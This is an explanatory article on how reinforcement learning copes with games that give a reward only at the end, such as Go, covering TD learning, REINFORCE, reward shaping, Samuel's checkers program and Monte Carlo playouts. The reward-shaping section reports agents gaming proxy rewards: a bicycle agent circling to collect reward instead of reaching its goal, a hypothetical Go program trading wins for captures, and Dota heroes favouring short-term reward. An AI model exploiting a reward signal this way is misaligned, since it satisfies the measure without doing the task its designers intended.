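# Reinforcement learning in games with no running score, and how self-play supplies the signal

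## What a learner needs from a game, and what Go provides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used games to develop the method since the 1950s, partly because a computer can play so many of them.

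Most Atari video games award points throughout play, and this running score can serve directly as the reward. The board game Go gives no reward until the game ends, and then only a win or a loss against one particular opponent. The same is true of chess. Programs now play both games far better than people do, and the best known of them learned largely or wholly by self-play. They trained on games in which current or earlier versions of the learner played both sides. Self-play can make the final result informative enough to learn from, but only under conditions that some games and many other tasks don't meet.

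### Points during play: the Atari agents

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues applied one learning method to 49 Atari 2600 games, training a fresh network for each. Their program, the deep Q-network (DQN), received little beyond the pixels on the screen and the game's score. Its reward at each step was the change in the score, so knocking out a brick in Breakout gave an immediate reward, and a step with no change in score gave zero. Because scoring scales vary widely between games, the team set every gain to +1 and every loss to −1 during training, which meant the program could not distinguish large gains from small ones.

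Such a program learns a policy, a rule or network that gives the probability of each move in a position. DQN's policy usually took the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one (one time in ten for most of training). The value is a forecast of the reward still to come. Mnih and colleagues defined it as a sum of future rewards, each multiplied by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a point a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as a point now.

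An agent's value estimate can change before the reward arrives. The Breakout agent's estimate was about 17 while it was clearing the lowest bricks. The estimate rose to about 21 when the ball was about to break through to the top of the wall, before the extra points had arrived, and passed 23 once the ball was through and could bounce along the top, destroying bricks with no further help. In Pong, the estimate for the action "down" fell to −0.9 while the ball was still in flight, because moving down would have lost the rally. Frequent points make such estimates easy to correct, because the agent can soon compare them with a +1 or −1.

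A game with a running score can still be hard to learn. Mnih and colleagues point out that feedback on an action may come only after many thousands of steps, and their program, DQN, did worst relative to a human player in Montezuma's Revenge, which demands long stretches of planning. But even in such games the score measures skill, so the team could compare DQN with a professional games tester without having them play each other. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, DQN scored above 75% in 29 of the 49 games.

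### How a game of Go is decided

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone of their colour on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid, starting with Black. Stones never move, but a connected group with no empty intersection next to it comes off the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, but may not recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Two passes in a row end the game.

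The rules of Go define its objective exactly. *The game of Go* (1995), by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, sets out the whole game in ten short rules, and the last two determine the result. Under this method, called area scoring, each player scores one point for every intersection her stones occupy and one for every empty intersection that connects only to her colour, and the higher score wins. Since the first move is an advantage, White usually receives a fixed bonus, the komi, and a half-point in the komi rules out ties. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), by Silver, Huang and colleagues, introduced Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and used a komi of 7.5. With that komi, if the players divide all 361 points between them, Black needs 185 to win, because a split of 185 to 176 gives Black the game by 1.5 points, while 184 to 177 gives it to White by half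 a point.

Go does not award points during play. A player who captures ten stones has probably gained something, but no rule credits the gain at that moment, and under area scoring prisoners are worth no points. Go also has no measure of skill apart from an opponent. The final margin depends on how strong the opponent is, so a twenty-point win over a beginner shows less skill than a half-point win over a champion.

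Human players rarely play a game of Go to the very end. They stop when both can see who owns each area, agree which stones are "dead" (still on the board, but beyond saving), remove those stones and count. An untrained program can't make these judgments, which makes its games hard to score. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues faced this problem with AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that began with random moves, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They also cut games off at 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, so play could stop in the middle of a fight. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules that people use give no well-defined score when territorial boundaries are still open, so the team used Tromp-Taylor scoring for self-play and kept Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games.

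Tromp-Taylor scoring counts every stone on the board, even one that cannot avoid capture, and an empty point that connects to both colours counts for neither. Any arrangement of stones therefore has a definite score, however unsettled it is. If both sides pass while a single hopeless white stone sits in a large, otherwise empty black corner, the empty points around it connect to both colours, and Black gets none of them. Black has to capture the stone first to score the corner. Under area scoring the extra moves don't lower Black's score, because a black stone counts the same as the empty black point it fills.

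Territory scoring, used in Japan, counts surrounded empty points and prisoners, so a player loses points by filling in her own territory. This makes it awkward to settle disputes by playing on. KataGo, an open-source Go program, scores the game immediately under area rules, but under territory rules it continues through two clean-up phases. In the second, players get one point per move as compensation, so they can capture dead stones without loss.

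### The outcome and the value of a position

In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues treat Go as a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain equals the other's loss. A position s includes the stones and the player to move, and for Go it must also include some history because of the ban on repetition. A legal move a leads deterministically to the next position, f(s, a). The reward is zero until the final position, where it equals the outcome z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

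In a game of 150 turns, the first 149 bring a reward of zero. The reward at the end applies in full to every move, with no discount for earlier ones. Working out which moves deserve credit or blame for the result is called the credit assignment problem.

The value function for Go is correspondingly simpler than the one for Atari. With only one reward to forecast, the value of a position under a policy p is the expected outcome when both sides play by p:

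v(s) = E[z | position s, both sides play by p]

A value of +1 means the player to move is certain to win, and −1 means they are certain to lose. Without draws, the probability of winning is (1 + v)/2. AlphaGo resigned when its best available value dropped below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning. Value depends on the policy the players follow as well as the position on the board. A position that strong players would nearly always win may be close to even between beginners who cannot see how to use the advantage.

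One value function escapes this dependence. If both sides play perfectly, each position has a fixed result, the optimal value v∗(s), and a short recursion defines it:

v∗(s) = z, if the game is over in s;

v∗(s) = the maximum, over all legal moves a, of −v∗(f(s, a)), otherwise.

The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent after each move, and whatever is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player who just moved. For example, a board might have one neutral point left and everything else settled, with Black to move. Black has 184 points, and White has 176 plus the komi of 7.5. If Black takes the point, Black wins by 185 to 183.5, so v∗ is −1 for White, who is now to move, and +1 for Black. If Black passes, White takes the point and wins by 184.5 to 184, so v∗ is +1 for White and −1 for Black. The maximum of +1 and −1 is +1, so the position is a win for Black, and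 the move that gives this maximum, taking the point, is the winning move.

This procedure would solve Go completely if applied backwards from the end of the game, but the game is too large. A game with b legal moves per position and d turns has roughly b^d possible sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues give b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, which makes about 10^123 sequences, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go, which makes about 10^360. A machine that examined a billion billion sequences a second for ten billion years would get through about 10^35. Different move orders often lead to the same position, and clever search can skip many branches, but these savings are too small to make the full board solvable. Very small boards can be solved exactly. In 2002 a program solved 5×5 Go and found that Black wins the whole board with best play.

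Silver and colleagues describe two ways to shrink the search. A program can reduce the depth by stopping after some number of moves and using an estimate of v∗ in place of everything that would follow. It can also reduce the breadth by considering only the moves that a good policy makes likely. Monte Carlo tree search, the lookahead method in AlphaGo, can use both. Both require knowledge that the rules do not contain in usable form.

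### A verdict, a judgment and an opponent

A program learning Go needs the result of each finished game, a way to judge unfinished positions, and an opponent strong enough that beating it is evidence of skill. The rules provide only the result. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a program can compute it from any final board instantly, without a human referee. This is a considerable advantage, since many tasks outside games have no automatic way to judge the outcome.

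In principle, the rules of Go determine the value of an unfinished position, because they determine v∗. In practice, nobody can compute v∗ for the full board, so a program has to get its estimates some other way. A Go player at move 60 has no official score to use as a rough guide, unlike an Atari player, who can see a running score.

The rules of Go require an opponent, but any player who makes legal moves will do. The meaning of z depends on who that opponent is. Almost any sequence of moves earns +1 against an opponent who always passes, and every sequence earns −1 against one who is far too strong, so in either case the reward carries no information about which moves were good. Atari's Pong also has an opponent, but that opponent is built into the game, and points arrive after each rally.

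Skill in Go therefore has to be a relation between players, and the usual way to express it is the Elo rating, a scale on which rating differences predict win rates. In its usual form, the probability that player A beats player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. In the AlphaGo paper, a gap of 230 points, roughly one amateur rank, gives the stronger player a 79% chance. That figure matches the base-ten formula above; the formula printed in the paper uses the natural exponential, which would give 64%. In the paper's tournament between programs, a version of AlphaGo spread over many machines, with 176 graphics processors, was rated 3140. Crazy Stone, then among the strongest commercial programs, was rated 1929. With that gap, AlphaGo should win about 999 games in a thousand.

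Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would change no prediction. Silver and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving the European champion Fan Hui his existing professional rating of 2908. The choice of opponents can also distort the differences. When Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero and its predecessors, they included the earlier matches against Fan Hui and the Korean champion Lee Sedol because, without games against people, the AlphaGo programs' ratings were unrealistically high.

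## Why a single result at the end is hard to learn from

A well-matched opponent makes the result of a game informative, but in Go the winner still receives a single +1 for about 75 moves. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) separates two difficulties in learning from such a reward. No teacher indicates the correct move at each step, and the delay makes it hard to tell which moves deserve credit, which is called the credit assignment problem. The simplest way to assign credit is to give every move an equal share.

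### Reinforcing every move of a won game

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a family of learning rules called REINFORCE that does this. After a complete game with outcome z, the rule changes the parameters θ of the policy by

Δθ = α (z − b) Σ ∇ ln p(a | s)

The sum runs over the moves the player made. For each one, ∇ ln p(a | s) is the direction to change the parameters to make move a more likely in position s. The step size α is a small positive number, and we can set the baseline b to zero for now. A win then makes every move the player chose more likely, and a loss makes every one less likely.

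Suppose one parameter w sets the probability of choosing the first of two moves, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−w)). It starts at 0, so both moves are equally likely. The player chooses the first move and wins. With α = 0.1, the rule raises w by 0.05 and the probability to 51.2%. A loss would have lowered the probability to 48.8%. The calculation does not include the quality of the move. If the player blundered at move 40 and the opponent failed to notice, the win reinforces the blunder as much as it reinforces the move that decided the game.

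The rule still works on average. A blunder turns up in lost games more often than a good move does, so over many games the reductions outweigh the increases. Williams proved that the average change in the parameters never points away from higher expected reward, and that it points in the direction of steepest improvement if every parameter has the same step size. The theorem does not guarantee that learning ends at the best policy. Even in a simple case with two actions, the program always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. Williams also found in simulations that the version with one reward per episode was especially slow, and attributed this to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

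### How many games one move takes

A short calculation gives an idea of how slow it is to learn from final results alone. If one move in a position wins 50% of the time and another wins 51%, their mean outcomes are 0 and 0.02, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. The outcome of a single game varies around that mean with a standard deviation of about 1, because all the other moves in the game affect it too.

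If the program plays n games with each move and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). For the true difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors,

0.02 = 2√(2/n), so n = 20,000

That means 20,000 games for each move, or 40,000 for the pair. Even then, the measured difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting an improvement from a 50% to a 60% chance of winning takes about 200 games for each move, while an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point takes two million.

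Small differences between moves matter in practice, since strong players rarely choose between a good move and a terrible one. In Tesauro's example of a hard choice, the two moves have winning chances of 84.6% and 84.0%. Telling them apart by results alone would take about 29,000 games for each move.

The 20,000 games measure how little one result reveals about one move, but they do not directly determine how long training takes. Every game provides some evidence about all of its moves at once, and a neural network applies what it learns in one position to similar ones. This generalization is necessary because a Go program hardly ever sees the same full-board position twice after the opening.

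The baseline b removes some of the noise. If a player already wins 90% of games from a position, the expected outcome is 0.8, so another win provides little new information. With b = 0.8, a win counts as +0.2 and a loss as −1.8. The average update stays the same, provided b does not depend on the move chosen, but the mean square of z − b falls from 1 to 0.36. This kind of baseline is an estimate of how good the position is, and a program can use that estimate for more than subtraction.

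### A value at every move

Suppose a program estimates the expected outcome for Black throughout a short game that Black wins, and the estimates are 0, 0.1, −0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, followed by the result, +1. The changes are +0.1, −0.6, +1.1, +0.1 and +0.3, which add up to 1, the difference between the result and the first estimate. The changes therefore divide the result among the steps of the game, with a large negative share for the second step, when Black blundered, and a large positive share for the third, when White blundered in return. Replacing z − b in the policy rule with the change in value that follows each move gives an actor-critic method, in which the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic.

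The program still needs a way to learn these estimates. One way is to wait for the end of each game and shift every position's estimate towards the final result. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed an alternative he called temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves each estimate towards the next one. If a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday says 75%, TD learning raises the forecast it would make in conditions like Monday's without waiting for Saturday. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used a version of this method in the 1950s.

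In its simplest form, the update after a move from position s to position s′ is

v(s) ← v(s) + α [v(s′) − v(s)]

with both values from the same player's side. At the last position of the game, the result z takes the place of v(s′).

A game that passes through positions A, B, C and D and ends in a win illustrates how the result affects the estimates for earlier positions. All four estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5. The program goes through the game four times, updating the estimates in the order of play.

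| Pass | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

On the first pass only D changes, because it is the only position followed by something other than 0. The win moves back one position per pass and reaches A on the fourth. In a game with 150 positions, the win would take 150 passes to reach the opening.

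A parameter called lambda (λ), between 0 and 1, speeds this up. Each time one estimate differs from the next, the method also adjusts earlier positions, multiplying the adjustment by λ for every step back. The table uses λ = 0. With λ = 0.5, the first pass alone would give D, C, B and A the values 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06. With λ = 1, all four would go to 0.5, the same as if the program compared each position directly with the final result.

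Learning from the next estimate can be better than learning from the real result, as Sutton's game example shows. A player reaches a new position, and from there a familiar one that has led to a loss 90% of the time, but this time the player happens to win. A method that uses only results would rate the new position as a winning one, while TD learning would rate it as poor because the familiar position usually leads to a loss.

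Sutton also tested the idea on a random walk along five positions with an exit at each end. The program had to predict which exit the walk would reach. He averaged the results over 100 training sets of ten walks each. The best λ was about 0.3 when the program went through each set once, and 0 when it went through the set repeatedly until the estimates settled. In both cases λ = 1, which relies on final results, did worst.

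The method depends on the later estimates being good. If the familiar position in Sutton's example usually loses but always wins when the player arrives from the new one, TD learning will get the new position wrong, at least for a time. Tesauro, who applied the method to backgammon, points out that the next estimate helps only when it is more accurate than the present one, and that dice make this less likely. Even accurate estimates may not give good moves. In Tesauro's example, two moves have winning chances of 84.6% and 84.0%. A network that estimates them as 84.2% and 84.3% is nearly right about both but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 71.9% and 62.1% is far off but picks the right one.

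Researchers training language models also have to choose between using one result for a whole answer and estimating a value at each step. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained largely by checking whether its final answers to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The training method generated a group of answers to each question, used the group's average reward as the baseline, and gave every word of an answer the same credit, much as REINFORCE does. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues presented later in 2025, instead restarts the model from several points within a solution, lets it finish several times from each, and uses the average result as that point's value. In their tests it learned more per update than a standard method whose learned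 value network was barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps.

### Late rewards and rare rewards

A running score solves the problem only when points come often. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has a running score, but Mnih and colleagues' DQN averaged zero points on it, against 4,367 for the human tester. To score, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap by rope, get past a rolling skull and reach a key, and one mistake can lose the player a life. If reaching a reward takes twenty correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a program acting at random will reach it about once in a trillion attempts. Until it does, every reward is zero, so REINFORCE with no baseline doesn't change the policy, and TD learning has no reward to carry back to earlier states.

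The reward in Go comes only at the end of the game, but every finished game has a winner, even when both sides play at random. A program that plays both sides therefore has a win to learn from in its first game.

In 2018 a program from OpenAI passed average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge by using a bonus for novelty. It trained one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random parameters, and received extra reward wherever the prediction was poor. This happened mostly on screens unlike those it had seen before. Within months Go-Explore, from Uber AI Labs, averaged more than 43,000 points by storing promising situations, returning to them and exploring from there. With some hand-supplied knowledge of the game, its best run scored nearly 18 million, far above the human record of 1.2 million. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all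 57 games in the usual Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge.

A novelty bonus is a reward added to those the game gives. Designers who know something about a task can also add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Shaping can reward the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for moving towards the goal but not penalising it for moving away. The program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it moved towards the goal.

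Klassen (2016) illustrates this with numbers in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every step earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds 3 for every step forward. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = +1, so a rider who goes back and forth for long enough will collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the two steps earn 2 − 4 = −2, as they did before any shaping.

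The general rule comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount per step, equal to 1 in Go. Whatever Φ is, every policy that was best before the change is still best after it, and no other policy becomes best. The authors also proved a converse: any extra reward that does not have this form can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

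The reason is that the additions cancel. Without discounting, the extra reward over a game that passes through positions s₀, s₁, …, s_T is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero whenever the game is over, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting position. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

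Suppose a Go program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and an extra 0.1 for every stone it captures. A loss with 25 captures would then earn 1.5 in total, while a win with 3 captures would earn only 1.3, so the program could learn to capture stones at the expense of winning. If the designer instead uses 0.1 times the number of captures as a potential, the program still receives 0.1 as soon as it captures a stone, but the sum of these bonuses is subtracted at the end of the game, so the total is again +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

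The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning, and a misleading potential can slow a program down. Ng, Harada and Russell made learning much faster with sensible potentials. In one test, on a grid, each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with 80% probability, or otherwise in a random one. The potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the number of moves left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another grid, the program had to collect flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had already collected.

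Both potentials estimate the value function, which is a good choice because shaping lowers the optimal value of every state by that state's potential. If the potential is the optimal value itself, the new optimal value is zero everywhere. A best move then has an expected reward of zero and any worse move has a negative one, so the program can tell them apart without looking further ahead. In Go, this shaping reward would be v∗(s′) − v∗(s), from one player's side, which is the same change in value that a critic supplies. So to shape rewards well in Go, a designer has to know who is winning in an unfinished position, which is the information the program lacked.

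### OpenAI Five's hand-set rewards

Designers often shape rewards without the theorem's protection. OpenAI Five was a program for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions for each hero, compared with 150 turns in Go. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that they wanted to maximise the chance of winning but trained on a longer list of rewards, which they drew up at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game. These are some of them:

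| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero concerned |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | the hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | the hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero concerned |

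Killing an enemy brings so much gold and experience that the team had to add a penalty to reduce the total reward. They made a similar deduction for the killing blow on a minor unit, which left that blow worth about 0.4.

The program also subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own to keep the game zero-sum. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and so collect more rewards late on. To stop the late game from dominating, the program multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, so a barracks destroyed at minute 40 was worth about 0.8 instead of 6. A setting called team spirit controlled how much teammates shared rewards. At 0 each hero kept its own, and at 1 all five received the average. At 0.5, if one hero earned 1 and the others earned nothing, that hero would get 0.6 and each teammate 0.1. Low settings worked best early in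 training, when the heroes were still learning to fight individually.

Berner and colleagues loosely based the list of rewards on potential-based shaping, but they state that that method's guarantees "do not apply here". One reason is that a hero who spends or loses gold receives no penalty to offset the reward for gaining it.

At one stage the five heroes began to move as a group along one of the three lanes between the bases, fighting whoever they met. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because they gave up the resources of the other two lanes. The team responded by adding a penalty of 0.15 per second for any hero outside its assigned lanes, though a later comparison suggested that the penalty had probably been unnecessary. In another case the team changed the game instead of the rewards. Early in training, Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, killed the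 heroes so reliably that they learned to stay away for good. The team therefore set Roshan's health at random in each training game, sometimes close to zero, so that the heroes could win the fight often enough to learn that it was worthwhile.

The finished program beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. The hand-set rewards made its training much faster, but they may not have been necessary. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only the final result and extended the period over which future rewards counted, from three minutes to an hour. The program learned far more slowly, yet it reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo. A hand-written opponent scored 100 on the same scale, and the full OpenAI Five eventually passed 250. The experimental program played the opening less well than the version with hand-set rewards, and it learned to coordinate its fights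 mainly towards the end of the game, close to the only reward it received.

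## Judging unfinished positions with piece counts and random playouts

The designers of OpenAI Five assigned a number to each thing they thought was worth having in the middle of a game. Chess programmers had done much the same since 1950, but they used the numbers to choose moves rather than to train a program. A procedure that scores an unfinished position is called an evaluation function, and it is used in place of the optimal value v∗.

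### Counting pieces in chess

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) scores a position by subtracting Black's total from White's. It uses the values that chess players commonly give the pieces: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts as 200, so that nothing can make up for losing it. Each side also loses half a point for each weakly placed pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, but also has two more weak pawns and eight fewer legal moves. The score is 2 − 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, slightly in White's favour. Shannon called the smaller weights rough estimates and thought that any chess principle probably had counterexamples.

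The program then looks ahead. In Shannon's example White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, which is +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White chooses the first of the three. This procedure, called minimax, uses the same recursion that defines v∗, but stops after a few moves and uses the evaluation in place of the result. The search has to continue until any exchange of captures is over, because if White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the count briefly puts White 9 points ahead.

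Between perfect players, a chess position can only be won, drawn or lost, but Shannon's scores vary almost continuously. He thought this was appropriate because real players make mistakes. A win may be easy for a player who is a queen ahead and very difficult for one who is only a pawn ahead.

A crude piece count can work well in chess if the search is deep enough, because many weaknesses eventually lead to the loss of a piece, which a deep search can find. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using a hand-tuned evaluation function and a very large search.

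### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon set his weights by hand, but Arthur Samuel of IBM wanted a program to find them for itself. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that used minimax with a similar kind of evaluation. The evaluation combined a piece count, in which a king was worth one and a half ordinary men, with 16 other terms, such as mobility and control of the centre, from a list of 38. As it played, the program adjusted the weights of those 16 terms and replaced the ones that seemed unimportant.

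Samuel's program used an early form of temporal-difference learning. Suppose it had scored a position at +4, and after one move by each side its search gave +10. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +6, so the earlier score was probably too low. The program therefore gave more weight to terms that had counted in its favour and less to terms that had counted against it.

For self-play, Samuel used two copies of the program. Alpha learned after every move, while Beta kept the same evaluation throughout each game. If Alpha won, Beta copied its evaluation. Once Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading adjustable weight to zero. This drastic change was meant to move Alpha away from weights that no small adjustment could improve. Samuel could also restore an earlier version by hand.

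The result of a game could therefore trigger a copy or a reset, but Alpha's regular corrections did not use it, whereas Sutton's later method used the result z at the last position. Samuel quadrupled the correction when delta was so large that a win or a loss looked almost certain, but delta was still a difference between two of the program's own scores.

Without z, a program's successive estimates can agree perfectly even though it has learned nothing. In the earlier example with positions A to D, removing the final +1 would leave all four estimates at 0, each matching the next. Samuel admitted in a note that his program ran this risk, because it might keep only terms that had nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so an evaluation based on it would never need correcting but would be useless for choosing a move.

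As a safeguard, Samuel fixed the weight of piece advantage, the term that set the program's goal. He pointed out that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. He believed that the fixed term prevented empty evaluations, but in principle the adjustable terms could still cancel it out. Piece advantage is also only a substitute for winning, since a player wins in checkers by leaving the opponent with no legal move.

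The learning was erratic. Alpha won three of its first seven games against Beta, eleven of the next fourteen and only two of the seven after that. At least 20 terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them regained it with their signs reversed. One cause was Beta's blunders. They raised delta, and Alpha treated the rise as a sign that it had scored its earlier position too low. Samuel made the corrections for a positive delta smaller, introduced new terms less often, and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6.

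People who played against Samuel's checkers program in the first series of tests came to describe it as a better-than-average player. But after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one king in a corner. The piece count stays the same in that ending until the last capture, so it gives no guidance on how to reach that capture. Samuel had solved a similar problem in a simpler version of the program, which memorised positions and their scores. He reduced each score slightly for every move the program had looked ahead to reach it, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one.

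Evaluations that agree with one another are useful only if they are also tied to real results. The natural place to tie them is the final position, where the rules give the exact value.

### Why Go has no piece count

A piece advantage in checkers is a good sign of who is winning. In Go, all stones are alike, and *A Machine-Learning Approach to Computer Go* (Bagdis, 2007) calls the number of stones on the board "a completely ineffective indication" of the strength of a player's position. Because players take turns placing stones, their totals stay close unless stones are captured, and a strong player will often give up a few stones to gain more elsewhere.

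What matters most is which stones will survive. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. An opposing stone placed in one eye would have no empty point next to it and would not capture the group, which would still have the other eye. A group that can make only one eye is normally dead, however large it is. A single move at the critical point can therefore decide whether 20 stones survive. Under area scoring, this changes the margin by at least 40 points, because one player loses those 20 points and the other gains them.

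In Go, a stone on the far side of the board may decide whether a chain of stones is captured. In a sequence called a ladder, the attacker leaves a chain with one empty neighbouring point. The defender extends the chain and gains a second, the attacker takes one away, and the chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole chain. If it runs into one of the defender's stones first, the chain escapes. Most beginners can understand this, but Bagdis points out that a stone in the opposite corner may affect the outcome only after more than 40 turns, much too far ahead for a search that examines every move to reach.

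Territory is just as hard to count. A loose line of black stones at move 60 may mark out an area that Black will eventually own, or White may invade it and live there.

Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, concluded that Go programs were weak because of the difficulty of the evaluation function, though many people blamed the size of the board. They compared chess with Go on a 9×9 board. Small-board Go has about 10^40 possible positions and would take a search tree of about 10^85 nodes to solve, compared with about 10^50 and 10^123 for chess. If size were the main obstacle, programs should have played 9×9 Go better than chess, but in 2001 they were still far weaker at it than people were. Bouzy and Cazenave also rejected the explanation that programmers had simply worked less on the small board.

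Some of the earliest Go programs used influence functions, in which each stone spreads a value that fades with distance. In The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program by David Fotland, the value was proportional to 1/distance. An empty point two steps from a black stone and four steps from a white one would get 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4, so it leans towards Black. These values give a rough map of who controls which parts of the board, but a dead stone has as much influence as a living one unless another part of the program recognises that it is dead. Programmers therefore added libraries of patterns, searches for local captures and rules about groups.

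GNU Go, a free program, had separate modules for openings, invasions, capturing races and endgames. In one fragment of its code, a move that makes a solid eye can earn a bonus of 20, and a move that splits the opponent's groups earns at least 10. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay that reproduces this code, describes the program as wasting moves on making nearly safe groups completely safe and pursuing local fights when other parts of the board were more important. GNU Go played better than about a quarter of casual players.

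Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upward. Each rank of difference corresponds to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), by Gelly and colleagues, the strongest hand-built programs of this kind reached 6 kyu on KGS, an internet Go server.

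An opponent who looked for the programs' weaknesses could do much better than that rank suggests. In August 1998 Martin Müller, a 6-dan amateur, gave Many Faces of Go a handicap of 29 stones and still won by six points. A few months later the same program won the Ing Cup, an international computer tournament. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (2001), Müller judged most of its moves against him quite reasonable. He thought its main problem was that it fought a stronger player on even terms when it could have protected its huge lead with slow, safe moves.

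### Playing to the end at random

A program can also evaluate an unfinished position by playing the game to its end. In each playout, it makes quick moves for both sides until the game is over, then scores the final board. It runs many playouts from the same position, varying the moves, and averages the outcomes. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo method because it makes estimates by random sampling.

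The method needs neither expert advice nor training. In *Monte Carlo Go* (1993), Brügmann reported that a program with no Go knowledge beyond the rules played at about 25 kyu, a beginner's level, on a 9×9 board. Bouzy and Cazenave noted that by 2001 a very simple program of this type could beat much more complex ones on the small board.

Programs usually forbid random players from filling their own eyes, because otherwise the players would kill their own living groups and the game might go on indefinitely. With this restriction, play stops when only eyes remain, and a program can count the board without judging which stones are dead.

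Suppose Black is choosing between two moves, and the program plays 100 random games from each. Black wins 70 and loses 30 after the first move, for an average of +0.4. After the second, Black wins 55 and loses 45, for an average of +0.1. Each average has a standard error of about 0.1, so the first move is probably better for random players. With 10,000 playouts for each move, the error would fall to about 0.01. Running that many is practical because choosing random moves takes very little computation.

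Each playout ends in an outcome that the rules determine, so the average is tied to real results, unlike Samuel's evaluation. But the players in these games are very weak, so the average estimates the position's value under the playout policy, which may be far from v∗. It is useful only if positions that favour random players also tend to favour good ones. In Go they often do, because well-protected territory is likely to survive even when both sides play badly.

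Some randomness is useful even when a better policy is available. Gelly and colleagues consider a fixed policy that finds the best move in 90% of positions and a worse one in the rest. From a given position, it always plays the same continuation and makes the same mistakes. Adding randomness reduces the effect of any one mistake. It also distinguishes positions that are easy to win from those where only a few continuations win, much as Shannon's scores distinguish an extra queen from an extra pawn.

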